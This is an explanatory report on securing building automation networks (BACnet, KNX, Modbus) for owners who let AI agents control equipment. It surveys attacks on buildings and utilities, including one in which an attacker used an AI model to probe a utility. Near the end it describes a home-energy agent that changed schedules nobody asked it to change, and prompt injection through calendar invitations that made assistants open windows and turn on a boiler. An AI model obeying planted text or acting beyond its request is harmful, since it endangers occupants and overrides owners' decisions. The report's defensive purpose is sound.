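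The device then connects to a hub, which forwards messages between the devices on the network. Each end checks that the other's certificate has the right format, is in date and is signed by an authority it recognises. If the site distributes revocation information, they also check that the certificate has not been revoked. The two ends then encrypt their link with TLS, the method that protects web pages. A second hub can take over if the main one fails, and devices can connect to each other directly.

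An outsider without a certificate can no longer read the traffic or send commands on this part of the network. Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues therefore rate eavesdropping, false data and forged senders as fully prevented there. They based these ratings on an analysis of the standard, not on attacks on products, and considered only attackers from outside the network.

BACnet/SC restricts devices that hold certificates much less. ASHRAE acknowledges in its addendum that all devices inside a BACnet/SC network have equal authority. In the invented block, the energy agent's gateway would need a certificate to lower one set point, and the same certificate would let it send commands to every other controller on the network. The default checks also don't tie a certificate to a device number, so a compromised device could pose as the supervisory server.

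The hub also needs protection, because it decrypts each message before forwarding it. Someone who controls the hub can read messages, alter them or forge new ones. Running an agent's gateway on the same machine would be unwise.

### Permissions within BACnet

ASHRAE's addendum addresses the problem of equal authority. It became protocol revision 29 of the BACnet standard, according to ASHRAE SSPC 135's *Addendum 135-2020cp Now Published* (2024). Chipkin's *BACnet AuthRequest Service*, a software vendor's guide, lists the new rules as part of the standard's 2024 edition.

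The addendum adds the unique number that already identifies each BACnet device to the device's certificate, so a compromised device can't claim another device's number. It also separates open operations from protected ones. Open operations, which include most reading of sensor values, need no permission. For a protected operation, such as changing a set point, the controller checks for a policy that allows it.

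A policy specifies which device may act, on which controllers and for how long. It can require the device to be on the same network or directly connected, and it sets how strongly the device must prove its identity. It also lists what the device may do, using nine standard permissions. These include "adjust" for changing set points, "control" for changing the values that run equipment, "override" for commands with a high enough priority to block normal control, and "config" for changing a controller's programming.

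The controller can store the policy, or the sender can include it with the request as a token signed by an authorization server that the controller recognises. Tokens suit temporary access because nobody has to change the settings of each controller. For example, the maintenance agent's gateway could have a token that allows it to override one air handler for the two hours of a test. Another device could not use the token if it were stolen, because it works only for the device whose number it contains.

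In ASHRAE's example, a compromised controller that regulates the air supply to one room could still send false information to its air handler, but it could not write to other equipment as if it were the operator's workstation. The authorization server must also alert a person or a management system when it refuses a request or grants less than the sender asked for. Such an alert could give the owner an early sign that an agent is trying to do something outside its job.

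These permissions are a large improvement, but they are coarser than an owner might expect. A standard permission covers a type of operation on a whole controller, so if a controller holds the set points for ten rooms, "adjust" may cover all ten. Manufacturers can define extra permissions for particular points, but the owner would have to ask whether they have done so. A policy also doesn't limit the values an agent can set. An agent that is allowed to change a set point to 21°C can also change it to 35°C, unless the controller or the gateway limits the temperature.

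The certificate identifies a BACnet device, which for an agent is its gateway. Agents that share a gateway therefore share its permissions, so each agent needs a separate gateway with its own number and certificate.

Older equipment weakens the scheme further. A first-generation BACnet/SC device can't present a token, so the controllers it commands need a stored policy for it. If a message passes through an older hub or router, the next device that follows the new rules removes the sender's identity, because the older device never checked it. The message still arrives, but without strong proof of who sent it. An owner can refuse protected operations in such cases, but this also blocks some legitimate devices until someone replaces the older hub or router.

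Permissions also can't show why a command was sent. In a prompt injection, an agent reads text planted in its source material and follows it as an instruction. A maintenance agent misled by a doctored manual would send its commands through the usual gateway, with a valid certificate and valid permissions. Narrow permissions would limit the damage, but they wouldn't stop the controller from carrying out a harmful command that they allow.

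### KNX Data Secure and KNX IP Secure

KNX has two secure versions. KNX Data Secure protects the content of KNX messages on any KNX medium, including the ordinary two-wire cable. It is the only secure version in the survey by Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues that tries to cover wired links, wireless links and internet-protocol networks. KNX IP Secure protects KNX messages only while they cross an internet-protocol network, for example between routers on different floors.

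Each Data Secure device comes with a unique key, typically printed on a sticker. The installer enters this key in ETS, the KNX set-up software. ETS creates a second key for managing the device and sends it over, encrypted with the first. The device then accepts changes to its settings only from someone who has the second key. ETS also gives the device separate keys for the functions it takes part in. The device can use these to encrypt its telegrams and add a code that shows nobody has altered them. Each telegram also carries a counter, which lets receiving devices reject old copies.

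A valid telegram shows that the sender has the key for that function. Devices reject telegrams made without the right key, so the keys limit which points a sender can change. If the installer in the invented block used separate group addresses for reading the blinds' positions and for moving the blinds, the owner could give the agent's gateway only the keys for reading. The keys for moving the blinds don't limit how far or how often an agent can move them. Every device that shares a key can send with it, so the key alone doesn't show which device sent a telegram.

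In KNX IP Secure, software needs a password to manage a device and sets up a new encryption key for each session. Everyday messages to many devices at once use a single key that all the devices share. That key shows only that the sender belongs to the group, and it does not restrict the sender to particular points. Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues warn that anyone who extracts it from one device can read past and future messages.

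The survey's favourable ratings assume that every device on the network uses the secure version and that installers turn on both encryption and message authentication, but Data Secure lets an installer leave one or both off. The ETS project file also becomes more sensitive, because it holds the keys as well as the names. A former contractor who still has a copy may therefore have the keys too. If nobody has a copy, someone may have to reset the secure devices one by one and set them up again from their stickers.

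### Modbus/TCP Security

Modbus/TCP Security sends Modbus messages in their usual format over a TLS connection. The client and the device check each other's certificates before they exchange any data, and nobody else can read or alter the messages.

TLS does not limit which registers a valid client may write. Any such limit must come from rules in the device or a gateway, and the owner should ask the manufacturer whether a meter can give one client permission to read and another permission to write. Modbus/TCP Security covers only Modbus on IP networks and does not protect a meter on a serial cable, so in many buildings the secure connection would end at the gateway.

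### Why most buildings still use the basic versions

In an early 2023 study, the market research company BSRIA found that 77% of projects worldwide specified BACnet, up from 64% in 2018, according to BACnet International's *BACnet Protocol Expands Dominant Market Share in Latest Market Research Report*. These figures cover every version of BACnet. BACnet International's *BACnet Adoption Market Research Report* (2023) quotes BSRIA's view that the secure version was still at "an embryonic stage".

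Marek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that installations were moving to secure protocols. But Zhang and colleagues report that most BACnet systems in use still consist of management software, routers and devices without the secure parts. The two-building university system that Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues studied used basic BACnet and KNX, with firewalls and a divided network to limit access.

One reason is the age of the equipment, since controllers often stay in ceilings and plant rooms for decades. BACnet/SC also works only on internet-protocol networks, and there is no secure version for the serial cables that connect many room controllers. A building that adopts BACnet/SC therefore usually needs a router to translate between the secure network and the serial cables, and the protection ends at that router.

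Zhang and colleagues connected management software to a controller on a serial cable through a secure hub and two routers. Malformed messages from the serial cable travelled through the secure part of the network and crashed a process in the management software. The researchers didn't need a certificate or have to break any encryption, because the routers forwarded the messages as normal traffic. Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues, in a survey that shares three authors with this paper, had rated denial of service as fully prevented on the secure part. Their rating excludes serial cables, so the two papers don't strictly contradict each other. But few owners have a building without such cables, so the experiment is a better guide to what they should expect.

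Staff also have to renew certificates, because a controller with an expired one can't open a new connection to the hub. It would probably keep running its own control loop, but the operators would no longer see what it was doing. If 100 controllers in the invented block had certificates that lasted a year, the staff would have to renew about two a week or pay for a system to do it automatically.

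ASHRAE SSPC 135's list of changes shows that the BACnet standard gained a procedure for replacing BACnet/SC certificates only in January 2022, more than two years after BACnet/SC itself, and a common file format for certificate requests in June 2024. BACnet International (2024) announced an early test version of a certificate authority tool in April 2024. Marek and colleagues add that facilities departments usually install building systems with little involvement from IT staff, who are more likely to know how to manage certificates.

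Opinions differ on how hard the change is. Automated Logic (2026), which sells building controls, tells customers they can upgrade existing systems easily, mainly through software updates, but Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues expect device upgrades and a lot of manual work. Both may be right about different equipment. A recent controller on an internet-protocol network may need only new software and a certificate, while a 20-year-old controller on a serial cable can't use BACnet/SC.

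The standard doesn't require anyone to switch to BACnet/SC. ASHRAE's *Proposed Addendum cb to Standard 135-2024* (2026), a draft for public review, lists BACnet/SC as one of nine types of link. It would remove an obsolete type and keep the unprotected BACnet/IP and MS/TP. A new product can therefore comply with the standard and still have no security. Buyers need to ask for BACnet/SC and the new permissions, and check for both in the conformance statement the manufacturer publishes for each product.

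### When to replace, add a secure gateway or isolate

An owner can make different choices for different parts of the building, depending largely on whether an agent needs to command a device and what a wrong command could do.

A secure gateway or router is often the most practical choice for old equipment. It checks certificates on one side and uses the old protocol on the other, so the controllers behind it can stay as they are. It can also refuse requests for points that are not on its list. But it can't stop someone who connects directly to the old cable, so the cable and the control panels need physical protection. The gateway should also reject malformed messages from the old side, as the crash of the management software showed.

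Replacing a device makes most sense when an agent must command it, it could do serious damage, and no gateway can adequately protect it. Replacement is also worth considering when a device is due for renewal. Isolating a device, so that agents have no network path to it, is the right choice when the benefit of automation is small compared with the harm a mistake could do.

| Equipment in the invented block | Choice | Reason | What to check |
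|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory server and recent BACnet/IP controllers | Upgrade to BACnet/SC | Many of the agents' commands will pass through them, and new software may be enough | Support for permissions; a plan for renewing certificates |
| Serial BACnet controllers above the ceilings | Secure router in front | The serial cable has no secure version, and replacing every controller would be expensive | Locked panels; no other route to the cable |
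| KNX blinds and lights | Data Secure where the devices support it, otherwise a gateway with a short list of group addresses | The energy agent needs to move some blinds, but a mistake does little harm | Separate addresses for reading and moving; who has the project file |
| Modbus electricity meters | Gateway that can only read | The agents need the readings and have no reason to write | That the gateway blocks write requests, including those from other programs |
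| Old boiler controller in an unlocked plant room | Replace before an agent may command it | A wrong command could damage the boiler, and a gateway can't protect a cable that visitors can reach | Secure protocol, software updates and built-in temperature limits in the new controller |
| Fan that keeps smoke out of a stairwell | Isolate from both agents | A wrong command could endanger people during a fire | That no gateway, shared router or contractor's connection leads to it |

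During an upgrade, the old version of BACnet, basic BACnet/IP, may run alongside the new one for weeks. Anyone could bypass the new version's certificates by using the old one, so the owner should set a date for turning off basic BACnet/IP on the upgraded controllers. After that date, a technician can check that it is off by connecting a laptop without a certificate and trying to read one harmless value, such as a room temperature. If an upgraded controller answers, the old version is still on.

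## Flaws found in building products and attacks that have happened

The owner's upgrade plan puts gateways and secure routers in front of the old controllers, so the building now depends on the software inside those products. Researchers often find serious flaws in such software and show, usually under test conditions, what an attacker could do to a product. Records of attacks on working systems, which describe what the attacker did and how long the repair took, are much rarer.

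### What researchers have shown to be possible

The largest number of claimed flaws is in products from ABB, an engineering company that makes supervisory servers and controllers for buildings. In January 2025, SecurityWeek reported a researcher's claim that ABB's building control products had 1,000 vulnerabilities, some of which could expose many facilities to remote attack. ABB released patches.

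A figure that high probably reflects a few programming mistakes repeated in many parts of a product, with each instance counted separately. The total matters less than whether any one flaw lets a stranger in without a password, because an attacker needs only one. A patch protects a building only after someone installs it, which on a supervisory server often means paying a contractor and choosing a time when the operators can do without their screens.

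In March 2026, Honeywell and a researcher disagreed publicly about a vulnerability in the IQ4, a building management controller. The researcher said he had found thousands of IQ4 controllers exposed to the internet. Honeywell disputed how much harm the flaw could do in practice.

Arguments like this often depend on how people install a product. A manufacturer will usually assess a flaw in a controller that a trained installer has set up according to the manual, on a private network, while a researcher will usually assess it in the controllers actually in use. If thousands of IQ4s are on the internet, many installers did not keep them on private networks, which supports the researcher's concern. But a count of exposed controllers doesn't show how many an attacker could take over, or that anyone has tried. Whichever side is right, an IQ4 owner only needs to check that the controller requires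 a login, runs the current software and can't be reached from the internet.

Gateways are a bigger concern for a building with AI agents. In April 2026, Claroty's research group, Team82, published flaws in how LonTalk messages are carried over internet-protocol networks under the CEA-852 standard. LonTalk is the protocol of LonWorks, an older building control system. *Claroty flags IP flaws in building management systems* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the group found undocumented authentication mechanisms and problems with certain message types that could interrupt building services.

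The group demonstrated attacks on gateways from two manufacturers, EnOcean and Loytec. These devices can handle BACnet, Modbus and web traffic as well as LonTalk, so an attacker who gets in through the LonTalk software can reach equipment that doesn't use LonTalk. Later that month, SecurityWeek reported two flaws that Claroty's researchers had found in EnOcean's SmartServer. Attackers could use them to bypass the device's security and run their own programs on it remotely.

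This affects the invented block, whose owner plans to let the agents read the electricity meters through a gateway that blocks write requests. That rule is part of the gateway's software, so someone who controls the gateway can remove it, along with any KNX keys or BACnet certificates stored there. Owners of buildings that don't use LonTalk should still check whether their gateway has a LonTalk service running, and turn off every service they don't need.

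At a summit held by the security training organisation SANS, Amir Zaltzman of Claroty's Team82 showed that flaws in the power and cooling systems of data centres could let attackers disrupt the AI services running there. The manufacturers have since fixed the flaws.

Other fixes have taken years. SecurityWeek reported in December 2023 that ten flaws in Loytec's building automation products were still unpatched two years after their discovery. In March 2024 it reported that flaws in a Nice Linear door access product had been patched five years after they became public, by which time attackers were already using one of them.

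### How a flaw in a cloud service could reach many buildings

An attacker exploiting a flaw in a controller has to attack one building at a time, finding, reaching and exploiting each controller separately. A vendor's cloud service removes most of that work, because the vendor has already connected the buildings.

Typically, a gateway in the basement opens a connection to the vendor's cloud and keeps it open. The building's firewall allows the connection because it starts from inside. The gateway sends readings over this connection and can receive commands through it. A search for the building on Shodan or Censys may find nothing, but anyone who controls the vendor's service can send commands to the building.

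To keep customers apart, the cloud service checks which buildings belong to a facilities manager's account and refuses requests for any others. If a programming mistake breaks that check, one customer's login could work on every customer's buildings. An intruder could get the same access by stealing the account of a support engineer who looks after many sites, or by tampering with a software update that the vendor sends to all its gateways. If the energy agent's vendor served 300 buildings the size of the invented block, one such failure could expose 3.6 million points.

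None of this needs a flaw in the buildings' own equipment, because the controllers would receive normal commands from the usual gateway. SANS lists engineering firms, system integrators and vendors as increasingly common targets, partly because they have trusted access to many sites and detailed documents about them. It warns that compromising one supplier can give an attacker leverage over dozens of operators.

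One advantage of cloud services is that the vendor can repair a flaw once for all its customers, while a flaw in a controller may go unrepaired for years because each owner has to act. The owner can also limit the damage by having the gateway in the basement refuse commands outside a fixed range, even from the vendor, as long as the vendor can't change that range remotely. The owner should ask whether the vendor's staff can send commands to the building, and should know how to cut the connection without stopping the heating.

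### What manufacturers must now report in the European Union

Until recently, a manufacturer that learned of attacks on its building controllers could often keep quiet about them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) changes this for hardware and software sold in the EU, with reporting duties that apply from 11 September 2026.

A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively using and any severe incident that affects the product's security. It has 24 hours from learning of either to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer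 must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves.

These duties cover products already on the market, which matters for buildings with many old controllers. They can also cover a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. They don't apply to a flaw that a researcher has found but no attacker has used, so the Act would not have required early reports of most of the flaws described above.

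The duty to fix flaws starts later, on 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities in new products throughout a support period, normally at least five years, but a controller may stay installed for 20 years. The owner of the invented block should therefore get the support period in writing before buying a gateway. The owner should also give every manufacturer a contact address that somebody reads, since a warning sent to a contractor who has left may go unread.

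### What attackers have done to heating and lighting

In early November 2016, two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland, lost their heating and hot water in freezing weather. Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues list the case as an attack on a Finnish facilities services company. That company, Valtia, told the Finnish press that a flood of internet traffic had hit the buildings' controllers. The traffic made the controllers restart repeatedly, so they never ran the heating for long. Engineers restored the heating by limiting the traffic reaching the controllers.

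Disrupting these controllers required no login or valid command. A controller can usually run its equipment alone if the network goes silent, but these controllers failed when network traffic was too heavy. An owner can't assume that local control will survive every network problem, so it is worth testing local control before an agent starts sending its own requests.

The attack on a German building engineering company in October 2021 did more lasting damage. Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues report that attackers fully locked hundreds of its building automation devices. According to Limes Security, the Austrian company that helped with the recovery, about three-quarters of the devices in an office building stopped working, including light switches, motion detectors and blind controllers. Staff had to turn the lights on and off at the circuit breakers.

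Attackers entered a company's KNX network through a connection that someone had left open to the internet. They erased the devices' settings and then set the optional KNX key, which the installers had left unset. Without that key, the owners could not set up the devices again. Limes Security eventually recovered it from the memory of locked devices, so the company did not have to replace them. Other KNX sites in Europe suffered similar lockouts.

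In August 2023, CISA published an advisory about the problem (CVE-2023-4346). It repeated the KNX Association's advice that installers should set the key in every project and give it to the building's owner. The attackers had mainly used this key, a safeguard that nobody had turned on. In the invented block, the owner should check that the electrical contractor has set the key and keep a copy with the project file.

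### Attacks on the companies that serve buildings

Attackers can also use building systems to reach the main network, the reverse of the route from office computers to controllers that owners often worry about. Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues mention an attack in June 2022 in which skilled intruders took over the computers that engineers used to manage a building automation system, and from there got into the main network.

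Johnson Controls makes the Metasys building management system and runs the OpenBlue cloud platform. Over a weekend in late September 2023, attackers deployed ransomware on part of its internal office network and stole data. In filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the company reported disruption to its business applications and about $27 million in costs by the end of that year. It said it had contained the attack and had seen no evidence that the attack affected its digital products, including Metasys and OpenBlue.

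The case shows how close attackers can come to controlling buildings through a vendor's cloud, although it is not an example of them doing so. In letters to affected people in 2025, the company said the unauthorised access began on 1 February 2023, almost eight months before the ransomware. US officials looked into whether the stolen files included floor plans and security details of government buildings. Customers could do little except ask what information the company held about their sites and change any passwords it knew.

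A better example of the cloud risk is the March 2021 breach of Verkada, a company that sells security cameras connected to its own cloud. Intruders gained administrator-level access to Verkada's systems. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, this let them watch live video from more than 150,000 customer cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, without having to attack each hospital's network. The breach harmed people's privacy, but the same kind of access to a cloud heating service would have let intruders send commands to the heating equipment.

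### Attacks on district heating and water

In January 2024, a cyberattack on the local district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for almost two days in below-freezing temperatures. The company pipes hot water to buildings. The security company Dragos described the attack in July 2024, using information from Ukraine's Cyber Security Situation Centre.

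The attackers sent Modbus commands to the heating system's controllers, which then reported false measurements and stopped working properly. They had also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that gave the operators less information, so staff had trouble seeing what was wrong. Repairs took nearly two days. Investigators believe the attackers first got in nine months earlier, possibly through a flaw in an internet-facing router. The company had not properly separated that router, its management servers and the controllers from each other.

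Dragos named the attackers' program FrostyGoop and described it as the first known malicious software to use Modbus over internet-protocol networks to affect physical equipment. Modbus has no way to check who is sending a command, so the attack did not require faulty controllers. A building's meters and boilers may also use Modbus, but an attacker would still have to reach them. In Lviv, that seems to have taken months of preparation.

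The attacks on US water systems in July 2026 were simpler. According to Censys's summary of a CISA alert and a joint FBI and Environmental Protection Agency announcement, both from 30 July, attackers reached controllers exposed to the internet, changed their passwords to lock the operators out, and changed their network addresses so that they dropped off the network. The agencies reported incidents in at least seven states and named Rockwell Automation's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 series controllers as targets.

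Some communities had to boil their water, and some utilities ran their equipment by hand for long periods. The attackers apparently didn't need to understand how a treatment plant works to cause this disruption. As in the German KNX case, they locked the operators out. A building owner should expect the same kind of attack and needs an offline backup of each controller's settings and someone who knows how to run the building's equipment without its screens.

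### How often attackers probe building systems

Well-known cases don't show how often attackers try, but the security company Forescout records attempts on its honeypots, or decoy devices. Its *2024 Threat Roundup* (2025) found that building automation accounted for 9% of attacks on OT protocols in 2024, up from 1% in 2023. BACnet alone made up 7%.

Forescout's data come from decoys, not real buildings, and it counts every malicious interaction with a decoy as an attack. This includes attempts to guess a password and port scans, which only check what services a device offers. Forescout recorded more than 900 million attacks in 2024 across all kinds of equipment. An automated internet scanner could add many attacks to that total without its operator knowing or caring that some of the targets looked like air handlers.

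The increase also starts from a very small figure. *Forescout Announces 2024 Threat Roundup Report*, the company's press release as published by The Industrial, gives the share for 2023 as 2%, which would make the rise four- or fivefold instead of ninefold. And the categories don't match the equipment in a real building. Modbus made up 40% of the attacks, more than the building and utility categories combined, so Forescout must count most or all of it as industrial. A Modbus attack on a decoy that imitates an office block's electricity meter would probably not appear in the building figure.

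Newer figures suggest the interest has continued. Forescout's *2025 Threat Roundup*, published in January 2026, reports that attacks using OT protocols grew by 84% in 2025 and that BACnet's share rose to 8%. *Attacks on operational technology increase in 2025*, a Threat Beat article by Forescout's researchers, adds that attacks on building automation protocols increased by 33%.

The 33% increase for building protocols fits the other figures only if it refers to their share of all attacks, which would have grown from 9% to about 12%. With the 86% that Forescout gives for industrial protocols, that leaves about 2% for utilities. If the total grew by 84% and BACnet's share rose from 7% to 8%, the number of BACnet attacks roughly doubled. BACnet made up most of the attacks on building protocols, so the number of those attacks can't have grown by only a third.

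Forescout's decoys are better evidence of how attackers try to get in than of how many buildings they attack. BetaNews' *Industrial routers on the front line of attacks* describes a separate 90-day study in which 72% of the requests were attempts to guess a login for remote access. In the 2024 data, 95% of the usernames that attackers tried were generic ones such as "admin". Most attempts at guessing fail, but they take an attacker almost no effort.

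Forescout also found that CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities was missing at least 25 flaws in OT and connected industrial equipment that automated attacks were using. The affected products include door access equipment from Linear, a Loytec gateway, a Viessmann heating gateway and building management systems from ECOA and KevinLAB. An owner who checks their inventory only against CISA's list could wrongly conclude that nobody is attacking these products.

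### What AI has added for attackers

So far, AI has made familiar attacks faster and enabled people with less knowledge to carry them out. The best-documented real case is an attack on the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, one of several Mexican public bodies that an unknown attacker broke into between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos examined more than 350 of them. The OECD's public register of AI incidents includes an entry on the attack from May, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026).

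The attacker used two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude did most of the technical work after the attacker got into the utility's office network in January. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. But Claude found a server that linked the office network to the control systems, identified it, and assessed it as a valuable target, all within hours. It then tried to log in to the server by guessing the password. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

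Dragos concludes that the models added no new techniques against industrial equipment. They saved the attacker time and pointed to equipment the attacker might otherwise have ignored. Dragos recommends that owners not rely on prevention alone, but it sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it benefits when owners follow this advice. The case is still a good argument for prevention, since a password the attacker couldn't guess was apparently enough to protect the control systems.

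In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported on tests in an isolated OT laboratory, where AI models worked through eight scenarios on industrial systems they had not seen before. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment. In one case, a model went from a compromised device at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

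That time excludes the first break-in, because it started after the edge of the network had already been breached. It includes the crossing into the control network, which is where the Monterrey attack failed. The tests show that current models can do this kind of work when a route exists, but not how often anyone does it to a real utility or office block, or how often it would succeed against a site with alert staff and good passwords.

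The results also depend heavily on the model. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks but not carry them out. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of the models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best American model with openly downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2%, and the best foreign one in 36.2%. Frenos did not name the models, and its chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, thinks better supporting software would have raised the scores.

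No company can block a user who runs an open model privately. Open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so attackers will probably have the abilities of today's leading models, without their restrictions, during the working life of any gateway that an owner buys now.

Many building systems have been hard to attack partly because few people understood them, but language models are weakening that protection. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint, quoted in Alspach's *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026), estimates that working out an attack on a rare system with a language model takes "$3 and three minutes". The figure is illustrative rather than measured. A cryptic point name such as "AHU3_SAT_SP" won't slow down an intruder who can use a model to explain it. The specialists in the same article still rank exposed equipment,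 weak passwords and poorly divided networks among the main risks.

### Which weaknesses recur

The five attacks on heating, lighting, water and a building supplier differ in scale, but the published accounts of how the attackers got in have a lot in common:

| Attack | Way in | Password or key | What made the damage possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2016 | No break-in; the internet could reach the controllers | Played no part | Controllers restarted under heavy traffic |
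| German KNX site, 2021 | Connection left open to the internet | Optional key never set | Anyone who connected could set the key |
| Johnson Controls, 2023 | Not published | Not published | Access went on for almost eight months |
| Lviv, 2024 | Possibly a flaw in a router facing the internet | Not established | Poorly divided network; Modbus commands without authentication |
| US water systems, 2026 | Controllers exposed to the internet | Not established | Attackers could change passwords and addresses |

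In three of the five cases, attackers could reach the equipment directly from the internet, and in Lviv they probably got in through an internet-facing device. None of the five accounts establishes that attackers got in with a default password. The problem was worse in the KNX case, where there was no password.

In late 2023, attackers linked to Iran took over controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. CISA and its partner agencies counted at least 75 affected devices, 34 of them in the US water sector, and reported that the attackers probably got in because the devices were on the internet with default passwords. These two weaknesses often occur together, and a controller that isn't on the internet is much safer even if its password is poor.

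These five attacks are too few to estimate how often such attacks happen, and they are not a random sample. We know of them because people lost their heating, lights or water, or because a listed company had to tell its investors. An intruder who quietly read a building's door records for a year would be missing from the list. The published accounts don't show that the attackers used any of the ABB, Honeywell or EnOcean flaws, but attackers have tried to exploit flaws in similar products on Forescout's decoys.

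For the invented block, this evidence suggests dealing with the lift company's modem first, because it is a way in from the internet that nobody in the building controls. Setting the missing KNX key comes next, since it takes an afternoon. Updating the basement gateway can follow, but it has to happen before either agent gets a key to it.

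## Deciding what an AI agent may read and change

Once the basement gateway is up to date, the owner of the invented block can issue keys to the two agents. Before issuing them, the owner has to decide what each key will allow. The vendors will have suggestions, and it helps to know how much experience those suggestions are based on.

### What is in use and what is still a prototype

Several companies already sell AI systems that read from existing building management systems, and some also write to them. R-Zero connects to a building through its own gateway. According to Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026), it tracks nearly 3,000 pieces of equipment and more than 97,000 live data streams. It mostly recommends corrections and measures the results, but it can also adjust ventilation automatically to suit how people are using a space.

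R-Zero's claims about its results need careful reading. In a New York office tower of about 650,000 square feet, it identified $77,000 of possible savings in 30 days, but that doesn't show the money was saved. It also claims heating and cooling savings of about 30% in the administrative areas of hospitals, but the rooms it monitored were empty enough to go into standby about two-thirds of the time, so a busy office floor would have less to save. The 5.5 million square feet that R-Zero added in about three months is space under contract, and some of it may not be connected yet.

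Noda, another vendor, offers more automatic control. Its *Does Agentic AI Work With Your Existing BMS?* describes a platform that continuously reads live data and writes corrections within limits the owner has approved. The platform connects through a read-write device on the building's network. Noda recommends letting an agent fix low-risk problems, such as a drifted set point, on its own and requiring approval for changes that affect cost, comfort or safety.

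That division is sensible in principle but hard to apply. A set point rarely changes unless somebody changes it, so an agent that "corrects" one may be undoing an operator's decision. Almost every set point also affects comfort and cost. The owner needs to define the division by listing particular points and values.

Honeywell announced new products on 10 November 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Honeywell Technologies Introduces AI-Powered Building Automation, Fire Safety and Security Innovations* (2026) lists autonomous building management among their aims. Because the range covers fire safety as well as heating, a buyer should ask which points each product can write to and whether any of those points belong to the fire system.

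Independent evidence is thinner. The studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed reported no sustained operation in a building, so most of what researchers know comes from prototypes. One of these, from December 2025, is a home-energy agent described in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents*. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o model and real energy data from four houses, but the appliances it controlled were simulated. The researchers gave it 120 requests for each house:

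| Type of request | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General information | How to add a new device | 98% |
| Memory | Remember a preference for the fan | 97% |
| Device status and control | Set the air conditioning to 20°C | 86% |
| Energy analysis | Energy used last month | 77% |
| Schedules and automation | Turn on the coffee maker at 7 | 74% |
| Cost | Amount spent on air conditioning | 49% |

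Partly correct answers earned half a mark, so these figures overstate how often the agent was completely right. Only 21 of the 80 answers about cost were fully correct. Some of the errors on schedules arose because the simulation gave the agent incomplete information. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably score higher. The ranking of the tasks is more informative than the exact scores. The agent did well on single commands and badly on calculations with several steps.

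The agent also chose the right tools 94% of the time, but its answers were only 79% accurate on average. A log of correct tool use is therefore weak evidence that the agent got the correct result.

A larger prototype followed in January 2026. *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) describes a framework in which a coordinating agent makes a plan and 11 specialist agents carry it out with 72 tools. The prototype ran entirely in simulation. Of 3,975 test runs, 50.0% scored above 70% for accuracy and 46.1% scored below 30%. Jiang and colleagues call this "all-or-nothing" behaviour. It occurs because an early planning mistake tends to spread through the later steps.

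Many of the runs used small models that fit on a local computer, which lowered the scores. The one commercial model in the test, GPT-4o mini, kept its accuracy between 91% and 95%. But with any model, a long job in a building may get worse with every step if it starts badly, so the agent's software should stop at the first command that fails and ask for help.

### Misreading a point or doing more than asked

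An agent can have a valid key, follow every network rule and still do the wrong thing. The simplest cause is a mistake about what a value means. In the home-energy study, some of the agent's answers reported kilowatts as kilowatt-hours. Kilowatts measure power at one moment, while kilowatt-hours measure energy used over time, so a 2-kilowatt heater that runs for three hours uses 6 kilowatt-hours. The agent also took figures from the cooling system's record, called "air", when it should have used the heating system's.

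There are many more chances to make this kind of mistake in an office block. R-Zero and Noda both describe inconsistent point names as a normal problem in large buildings. Noda deals with it during installation by mapping each building's points onto a standard model. Mapping a point incorrectly would affect every later command to it, however well the agent reasoned. Before allowing an agent to write to a point, an engineer should change the point's value slightly by hand and check that the expected equipment responds.

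The home-energy agent sometimes did more than the user wanted. When asked to recommend an energy-saving schedule, it also changed the devices' schedules without asking. In another test, the user wanted the television to turn off when nobody was in the room. One house had no television on its device list, so the agent scheduled changes to the living room's lights and air conditioning instead.

The study presents the second case as a sign of adaptability. In an office, the same behavior could leave tenants without cooling because of an unrelated request. Asking an agent only to recommend is therefore not a reliable restriction if the agent also has a tool that can write.

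### Following instructions in someone else's text

Prompt injection can make a harmless request trigger a physical action. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested this on assistants that use Google's Gemini models by planting instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user later asked an ordinary question, for example about upcoming meetings, the assistant followed the planted instructions. In tests on the researchers' own accounts and homes, it opened windows and turned on a boiler. In other tests, it deleted calendar events and leaked emails.

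The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. The ratings are their own judgement of how much harm each threat could do and how easy it would be to carry out, made on a scale they adapted from the car industry.

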